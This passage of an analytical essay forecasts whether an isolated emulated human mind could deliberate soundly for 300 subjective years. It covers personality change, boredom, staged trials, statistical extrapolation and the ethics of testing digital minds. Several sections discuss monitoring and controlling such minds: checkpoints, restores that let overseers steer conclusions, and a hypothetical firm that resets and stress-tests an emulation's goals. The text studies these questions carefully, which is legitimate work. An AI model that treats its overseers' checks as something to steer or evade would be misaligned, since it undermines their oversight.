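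The row about middle-aged men is the best guide to a deliberator, who would also start as an adult, but what it implies about 300 years depends heavily on the assumptions. On the most stable scale, the correlation after 30 years was 0.74. If every further 30 years changed the ranking as much as the first 30 did, the correlation after 300 years would be 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or 0.05. But some of the shortfall from 1 is measurement error, which doesn't build up. If the men's scores would have correlated at only 0.85 with a retest the following week (an invented figure), the 30 years account for a drop from 0.85 to 0.74, and the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.25 for the underlying trait. If genes and early life keep returning people to the same character, the correlation might never fall much below its value after 30 years.

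Old age may have caused some of the change in these studies. Harris and colleagues mention the loss of physical and mental abilities, which an emulation could avoid. But a person can keep every trait these studies measure and still change their values. For example, a conscientious deliberator could come to care only about the elegance of a theory, and would then be conscientious about that instead.

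### A woman aged 342

The best-known argument that very long lives go bad is about boredom. In "The Makropulos Case", published in 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a woman in a Karel Čapek play whose father gave her an elixir of life. Williams took her to be 342 and to have spent 300 years at the age of 42, though a closer reading of the play makes her 337. Everything that could happen to a person of her character has already happened to her. She has reached a state of "boredom, indifference, and coldness", refuses another dose and dies. Her extra 300 years are as long as the run in the example.

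Williams separated two kinds of desire. Some make sense only if you will go on living, such as the wish for food or for a painkiller. Others give you a reason to go on living, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. He called the second kind "categorical" desires, and thought that anyone who lived long enough would use them up. If the person's character stays the same, the things that could interest them run out. If it changes, new interests may appear, but it isn't clear why the original person should care about a future spent on them.

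Williams also considered a life devoted to intellectual enquiry, which is what a deliberator would have. He argued that enquiry would hardly be as fulfilling if there were nothing else to do, though it looks like the best hope because it is absorbing and opens up new questions. He also argued that someone completely lost in thought has, in a way, lost the self who wanted to live on.

In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*, John Martin Fischer (1994) argues that Williams keeps looking for a single activity that could fill an endless life, when nobody would expect one activity to fill an ordinary life. A long life could mix enquiry with friendship, love, art and sport. It could also include dull stretches, since we don't think a life of 80 years is worthless because some of it was dull. Fischer also argues that being lost in thought means only that you are thinking about something other than yourself,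 and that the thoughts are still yours.

Fischer accepts that some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove they can overcome a fear of heights may be delighted and never want to climb another. Other pleasures, such as good food and music, can be enjoyed again after a break. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, add that many projects don't run out, because new diseases need cures and people keep writing new novels. They think living for three hundred years or so wouldn't guarantee that a person lost every reason to go on.

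The philosopher Shelly Kagan has a better answer to this than Williams did. He imagines someone who, after doing mathematics for a very long time, meets a problem they have never solved and thinks "so what?" The problem is new, but solving it no longer feels like a new experience. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that the joy of mathematics may be one of those that come back. They and Kagan disagree about human psychology, and neither side has evidence from anyone much over 100 years old.

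Philosophers still disagree about Williams's worry. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, defends it for lives that are greatly extended but not endless. Samuel Scheffler holds that Williams's examples aren't specifically about immortality and apply just as well to a very long life, according to a discussion of his work published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Both views make the worry more relevant to a 300-year run because they don't limit it to endless lives.

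A. G. Gorman takes a position between the two sides that is useful for forecasting. On this view, some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an endless life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The people who choose a deliberator would be making that bet for someone else, after observing the candidate for a few decades at most. They could at least prefer someone who finds nearly everything interesting to someone with one consuming passion, even one for moral philosophy.

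Boredom could damage the result without making the deliberator ill. A bored person might end the enquiry in year 120 by accepting whatever conclusion was easiest to reach. But boredom also makes people abandon lines of thought that are going nowhere. If designers could edit the brain and removed boredom altogether, a deliberator might happily repeat the same argument for decades.

### The same 300 years in a city

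Comparing two deliberators who both live 300 subjective years at the same speed would separate the effects of a long life from those of isolation. One would live in a city with a million other emulations that run equally fast, and the other would live alone. Problems that both develop would come from living so long, and the loner's other problems would come from isolation.

Each mind would have to fit three centuries into one memory. The one in the city would have neighbours who remembered different things and would say so. If the loner misremembered an old argument, it would have only its notes to check against. Accumulated knowledge would also slow both minds down, although the city could divide the work among specialists so that no one had to know everything.

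Company probably helps most with inflexibility. A city of emulated minds could keep training newcomers who would criticize the old theories, so an old deliberator would at least find out that the young no longer agreed. A lone deliberator might grow just as rigid and never notice.

Isolation could make a mind's character more stable or less. Jobs, marriages and bereavements change people, and an isolated mind would be spared nearly all of them. But friends also keep people's characters steady by complaining when they act out of character. The personality studies don't show which of these matters more, because the people in them lived ordinary lives among other people.

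Fischer's answer to Williams depends heavily on the city. Friendship, love and family all need other people, and so does a steady supply of new novels. The outside world would publish only 110 days' worth of books during the 300 years. A lone deliberator would have enough old books, since reading one a week would take about 15,700 and a large library has far more, but would lack friends. Connie Rosati, a philosopher whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote with approval, thinks a greatly extended life would be undesirable mainly for people with narrow interests and people in badly impoverished circumstances. A lone deliberator's circumstances are, by design, close to impoverished in this way.

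So company at the same speed should reduce the loner's extra risks, but the city's residents would still have to live for 300 years. A forecaster who starts from the isolation studies and lowers the estimate to account for good company corrects only the part of the risk that has been measured. The added 1% a year in the example at the start of this section would remain.

### Judging a change of values

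A psychiatrist can recognise a severe depression without knowing what the patient was working on, and researchers can test reasoning on problems whose answers they know. They can't test values this way because nobody knows which values are right, and the deliberation would be unnecessary if someone did.

The size of a change in values is not a good way to tell reasoning from drift, because good reasoning can produce large changes. A deliberator might begin by caring mainly about their own country and, after fifty years of considering the arguments, come to care equally about everyone. Many people would call that progress, though it is a bigger change than most kinds of drift would produce. Unchanged values aren't reassuring either. Someone who holds exactly the same values in year 300 as in year 1 may have examined them and found them sound, or may have stopped considering new arguments in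 year 60.

We would learn more from the cause of a change, but causes are hard to see and can combine. Suppose that in year 200 the deliberator no longer thinks the suffering of distant strangers matters much. They may have found an argument persuasive. They may have been alone for so long that strangers stopped seeming real, or their memory may have kept an old conclusion about strangers and dropped the objections to it. Loneliness may also have made a weak argument look strong. In each case, the deliberator would offer reasons and probably believe them, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already feel.

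One rule suggested earlier is to check whether the person at the start would accept the change after hearing the whole argument. Nobody could apply this rule literally, because the argument took 200 waking years to think through. A copy of the original person who followed every step would be 200 years older by the end and might have drifted in the same way. A copy who spent two and a half years reading the notes would stay much closer to the original. But the later deliberator wrote the notes and decided what to leave out, and the shorter they are, the more the copy's acceptance depends on how well the deliberator can persuade.

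Checking the change in small steps is no safer. The deliberator could judge each year's changes to be improvements for 300 years and still end up with values they would have found appalling in year 1. Williams raised the same difficulty about the woman in the play, since a person's changed character is hard to measure against the one it replaced.

Outsiders could judge the conclusions themselves, but they would use their own values, which the deliberation was supposed to improve on. If they accept only the conclusions they already agree with, the deliberation was a waste of money, but if they accept everything, they have no protection against a deliberator who has become emotionally cold.

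A forecaster can still estimate separately the chance that the values change and the chance that a change comes from good reasoning. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the deliberator's values will have changed noticeably by year 300. If good reasoning accounts for nine in ten such changes, the chance of a bad change is 9%. If it accounts for one in ten, the chance is 81%. The personality studies and the interviews with prisoners give at least some idea of how likely change is, but none of how often it comes from good reasoning, because the researchers recorded how people had changed and did not try to judge whether they had good reasons.

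## Testing emulations in stages

Once someone has built a working human emulation, forecasters will no longer have to rely only on evidence from astronauts and prisoners. Researchers could run emulated people in isolation for one subjective year, examine them, and then decide whether to continue to a total of 3, 10, 30 and finally 100 years. Before each stage, every forecaster would write down the probability of each of the four outcomes by the end of that stage, because people tend to believe afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

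Each total is about three times the previous one, and 300 years is three times the final total. Forecasters would therefore make four threefold extrapolations, and learn how wrong each one was, before extrapolating to 300 years. Going straight from Mars-500 to 300 years would be a 210-fold extrapolation.

| Total subjective time | Running time outside at 1,000× | No serious problem if the hazard is constant | No serious problem if it falls |
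|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 hours | 94% | 94% |
| 3 years | 26 hours | 84% | 89% |
| 10 years | 3.7 days | 55% | 81% |
| 30 years | 11 days | 17% | 74% |
| 100 years | 37 days | 0.2% | 67% |

The percentages come from two of the curves that match Jack Stuster's Antarctic rate of 6% in the first year. Researchers would need about 4,500 people to tell those curves apart if each stayed one year, but only about 25 if each stayed ten years. On average, 20 of the 25 would have no serious problem in that time if the yearly rate fell, and 14 if it stayed constant.

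While the emulations are paused between stages, psychiatrists could take a month to review the results. But someone emulated at 40 would finish the last stage aged 140. If human minds start to go wrong at 150, the trial would end ten years before the problem appeared.

### Checking the copy first

Researchers can attribute a change in an emulated person to isolation only if they know the emulation worked to begin with. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as predictions of brain activity. A model can meet their own minimum requirements for a brain emulation and still be inaccurate.

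Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose two sets of tests. One compares the emulated network's activity with a real brain's, for example how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. The other compares the emulated person with the original on standard psychological tests, professional skills and private memories. The aim is to match the original rather than to score well, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

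The original would have to take the tests before the scan, because current methods of mapping synapses work on dead tissue and destroy it. No living original would be available for comparison in year 10. Linssen and Koene expect that moving into a computer could change a person's needs and goals, so they suggest testing the emulation immediately afterwards. In a staged trial, the emulation's first scores would be the baseline for all later tests.

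Slow faults are harder to find, because recordings of brain activity are too short to show how a healthy brain changes over decades. Linssen and Koene warn that a long run at low fidelity could damage the emulated person. One way to look for such damage is to change the simulation itself, for example the length of the time steps it advances in, because steps that are too long can make neurons fire in unison when real ones wouldn't.

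If an emulated person became confused in year 6, researchers could go back to a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the emulation, and rerun the same years with time steps half as long. This would take about twice as much computation. One healthy rerun would prove little, since two runs soon diverge into different thoughts and experiences. If ten reruns with the shorter steps stayed healthy and ten with the original steps didn't, the step length would be the likely cause.

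### Measures and stopping rules

Mental breakdown is the easiest outcome to measure. A clinician could interview each person between stages, but a depression might start and end within seven years, so the emulated people would also need to fill in a questionnaire every week or so.

To measure reasoning, researchers would set a problem that takes months and compare the work with the same person's work on a similar problem in year 1. Linssen and Koene also list shorter tests, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning and the person has to notice. This would be a good check for the inflexibility that Robin Hanson expects after a century or two. People usually improve at such tests with practice, which can hide a decline. With emulations, researchers could start a second copy from the checkpoint and test only that copy, so the deliberator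 would get no practice, but they would then have to decide what to do with the extra person.

A questionnaire isn't enough to detect value change, because people can keep rating themselves as caring about humanity after that concern has stopped affecting what they do. Researchers could also offer choices that require a sacrifice, such as giving up a free week to help somebody outside.

Emulations that will deliberate as a group need to be tested together. Each member could write down an answer to a hard problem before the group discusses it and agrees on a shared answer. If the shared answer is always the one that the most stubborn member wrote down, the group has stopped deliberating.

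Every emulated person should be able to stop without anyone's help, and researchers should count each departure in the results. Researchers also need a rule for ending a whole stage, such as stopping when problems exceed the most pessimistic written forecast. Somebody has to apply these rules quickly, which is difficult when an hour's delay outside is six weeks inside the emulation.

Running the early stages at ten times human speed would help, because an hour's delay outside would last only ten hours for the emulation. The first three years would take about 110 days, as long as the whole 300-year run at full speed. But an emulation at that speed could get a reply to a letter the same day, so the trial would test milder isolation than the deliberator will face.

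### A comparison group with company

Researchers could turn the comparison between a loner and a city-dweller into an experiment by copying each person at the start, isolating one copy, and putting the other in a busy social world where everyone runs at the same speed. The two copies would be identical until they separated, which is a closer match than random assignment gives.

If both copies became ill, the cause could be either a fault in the emulation or the effect of living so long, and rerunning them with shorter time steps would help to tell which. But a fault might also appear only under strain. An emulation with a slightly inaccurate stress system might do well among friends and break down alone, where a living person would have coped. Researchers comparing the copies would then blame isolation for a problem caused partly by the emulation's inaccuracy.

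The social world also takes a lot of computing. If 25 comparison copies needed a town of 1,000 people, the town would use 40 times as much as the 25 isolated copies. Its residents would be emulated people too and would need the same protections.

### After ten good years

Suppose that one emulated person finishes the ten-year stage in good health. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott has a rule that turns this into a forecast, which Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, applies to crewed spaceflight. If nothing is special about the moment at which you observe something, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in its total lifetime. The chance that you are seeing the first tenth of it is therefore 1 in 10. Since ten years would be the first tenth of a run of 100, the chance of at least 90 more years is also 1 in 10. In general,

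P(lasts at least *Y* times as long again) = 1 / (1 + *Y*)

and here *Y* is 9. After the 100-year stage, *Y* for the remaining 200 years would be 2, so even someone who had completed the whole trial would have only a 1 in 3 chance of reaching year 300.

Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day he published it in 1993. It gave a 95% chance that each would stay in power for another 1/39 to 39 times as long as they already had, and 295 of the 312 cases decided by 2003 fell within that range. But this is a weak test because the range is so wide. For a deliberator in year 10, it runs from about three more months to 390 more years.

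The physicist Carlton Caves objects that Gott's rule applies only to an observer who doesn't know a thing's age. Someone who does know it should start with their beliefs about how long such things last and rule out every lifespan shorter than the present age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, points out that Gott's rule gives a 60-year-old a 50% chance of reaching 120. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old among the pets of his university department, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

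Gott wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come specifically to see it begin. He also wouldn't apply it to only the oldest dogs in a group. A staged trial has a similar problem. Overseers examine the deliberator in year 10 only because the examination was scheduled for then, and a different schedule would give a different prediction.

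In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defend the rule for cases where nobody knows anything else about how long such things last. They ask the reader to imagine two geysers, one that has been spouting for ten minutes and another that has been spouting for years. Even someone who knew nothing about geysers would be more surprised to see the second one stop. That seems right, but forecasters know much more about people than this person knows about geysers.

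*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reaches Gott's figures without assuming that the observation comes at a random moment. It starts with a constant hazard of unknown size and treats every size as equally plausible. The same method gave the 14 mission volunteers a 14% chance of staying for a century.

In this version, if the hazard rises in proportion to time, the chance of going from 10 years to 100 drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. If it rises exponentially, as the human death rate does in later life, a long record is no longer a reason to expect a long future. Ord also shows that the effect fades if the hazard can't fall below some minimum. If the minimum is the 0.29% yearly rate of ordinary depression, the 1 in 3 chance after the 100-year stage drops to about 19%.

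### A thousand copies of one person

Successful runs by more people would raise the estimated odds. If 20 unrelated people each finished ten years without trouble, a total of 200 person-years, the formula used for the mission volunteers would give the next person a 40% chance of lasting 300 years, compared with 3% after a single ten-year run.

The formula treats copies of one person as different people, so a project that enlarged its sample by copying could get a misleading result. A thousand copies would live 10,000 person-years in the ten-year stage, and if none had trouble, the formula would give 97%. But if the person had a rare talent for solitude, all the copies would have it, and their success would be poor evidence about anybody else.

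Survey statisticians have the same problem when they question whole classrooms, because pupils who share a teacher resemble one another. They calculate how many unrelated people a group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of copies, and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes, which is 0 if copies differ as much as strangers do and 1 if they all end up the same. If *r* is 0.5, a thousand copies count as 1,000 ÷ 500.5, or about two people, and ten copies count as 1.8. Treating the thousand clean runs as two people's runs reduces the 97% to about 6%.

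Nobody knows what *r* would be, but it may well be high. In Mars-500, stable differences between the men accounted for more than half of the variation in their self-reports. The early stages could measure *r* by running several copies of several people and comparing copies of the same person with copies of different people. If *r* were 0.5, a thousand runs would be far more informative with 40 copies each of 25 people than with a thousand copies of one person. Each set of 40 would count as nearly two people, for a total of about 49.

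Tests on copies are much better evidence if the eventual deliberator will be another copy of the same person. Ord notes that repeated experiments on a single object can distinguish an object that grows more robust from a mixture of objects whose fragile members fail first. An emulated person could go through the first year of isolation a thousand times, which no living person can do. But a thousand ten-year runs would all miss a software fault that takes 40 years to appear.

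### Checkpoints and relays

A designer could also avoid the extrapolation by never running any mind for longer than researchers have tested. A relay based on Hanson's limit would use three copies, each working for a century. A more cautious relay would use 60 copies of the person as they were at the start, each working for five years and leaving notes for the next.

Whether this reduces breakdowns depends on the hazard. The table uses the three curves from the Antarctic rate.

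| If the hazard is | Serious problems expected in one 300-year run | In 60 runs of five years |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 5,400 | 90 |
| Constant | 18 | 18 |
| Falling | 0.5 | 9 |

A relay of copies helps a great deal if isolation wears people down. If people adapt, as the English life-sentenced prisoners seemed to, a relay makes things worse, because every new copy has to go through the hardest years again. Designers could start each copy from a checkpoint made in year 5, after the person had settled in. But some prisoners settled in by becoming emotionally numb, and if the emulated person did the same, all 60 copies would start out numb.

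In every case, a relay of copies limits the damage, because a breakdown can ruin at most five years of work and the next copy has no memory of it.

A relay of five-year copies would lose continuity of thought. If each copy writes 1,000 words a day, the last one spends about half of its five years reading the others' notes. Over the whole relay, reading would take up 74 of the 300 years. Copies that read only a million-word summary would need about eight days each, but they would have to trust their predecessors about everything the summary left out. No copy could understand an idea that takes a person ten years to learn, unless somebody found a way to teach it faster.

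Restarting also resets the person's values every five years. This prevents slow drift and lets each fresh copy judge the previous one's conclusions by the original values. But if someone has to think about strangers for twenty years to care about them, no copy would ever come to care about them. The checks are also weaker than they seem, because each copy will probably fall for the same bad arguments as the one before.

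Another design keeps a single deliberator and restores a checkpoint only when something goes wrong. This preserves most of the continuity, but the deliberator loses anything they understood since the checkpoint and did not write down. It also gives the overseers a lot of influence, because if they restore a checkpoint whenever a conclusion alarms them, the run will end with a conclusion they like.

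A company might restart minds for less careful reasons. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical firm that keeps returning an emulation, Emma, to earlier states because she works better in them. The firm also lets her hand parts of a problem to copies that exist only until they have solved them. Sixty deliberators who each live for five years would also have some reason to object to such treatment.

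### When the test causes the harm

A trial that measures how often isolation causes serious problems has to isolate people until some of them develop those problems. At a constant rate of 6% a year, 25 people would have about 15 serious problems between them in the first ten years and 150 in a hundred. A thousand copies would have about 600 in ten years. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. On that view, a thousand copies that provide only as much statistical evidence as two people would still count as a thousand when they suffer.

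In Bradley and Saad's story, a company tests whether Emma is safe by putting her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. It also confines her and erases her memory when she makes the wrong choice. Bradley and Saad are writing about safety tests for AI, but an isolation trial would also confine its subjects and cut them off from others by design. They think testing such minds ethically is very hard but not impossible.

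The philosopher Anders Sandberg has proposed assuming that an emulation has all the mental properties of the original and treating it accordingly, including by developing equivalents of painkillers. By that standard, the one-year stage resembles NASA's CHAPEA, whose volunteers know the conditions and can leave, but no ethics committee has approved anything like the 100-year stage.

Consent should be easier to get than in Emma's case, because the researchers don't need to deceive anybody about where they are. But honesty would affect the results, because someone who knows that the stage ends after ten years can look forward to that, while the real deliberator would have to wait 300 years. To learn how people bear the prospect of 300 years, researchers would have to tell them that they faced 300 years, which would either be a lie or commit the researchers to the full term.

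Consent may also lapse as the person changes over the years. The volunteer would sign before the scan destroyed their brain, so only the emulation could withdraw consent. Bradley and Saad argue that the evidence of consent has to be stronger when a procedure mainly benefits others, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger. Bostrom and Shulman think consent is necessary for minds that can give it but doesn't reliably protect them, especially if someone has engineered it or made many copies of an unusually compliant person. Screening for people who never complain would therefore select those whom consent protects least.

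Bradley and Saad also consider a proposal to monitor the emulation for brain states that go with suffering in humans, and to prevent them. This would work better for a copy of a healthy adult than for Emma, who spends the equivalent of millions of years in states that few human brains ever enter. But nobody knows which brain states go with suffering in a 140-year-old. Relieving distress at the first sign would also prevent researchers from learning how bad it would have become. That matters only if the real deliberator would not get the same relief, so the designers should promise the deliberator every protection that the people in the trial had.

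Linssen and Koene imagine a suffering emulation asking the operator to end the run and destroy the backups. They compare this to euthanasia and expect operators and laws to differ on whether to allow it. Pausing the run is less drastic, but the paused person then depends on someone else to restart them.

Researchers could instead restart a distressed person from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. The restarted person wouldn't remember the distress, but the suffering would still have happened. Bradley and Saad argue that a benefit to one individual can't repair a wrong to another, so giving a later copy a pleasant life wouldn't make up for that suffering.

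Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that a later society can compensate them. Discussing a similar plan for Emma, Bradley and Saad reply that backups reduce the wrong of destroying minds by creating more minds. They also ask how anyone would decide when to make a backup, and what would stop an owner from eventually deleting it. A trial that saved 25 isolated people and their 25 comparison copies at the end of each of the five stages would leave 250 saved people, each of whom could reasonably ask to go on living.
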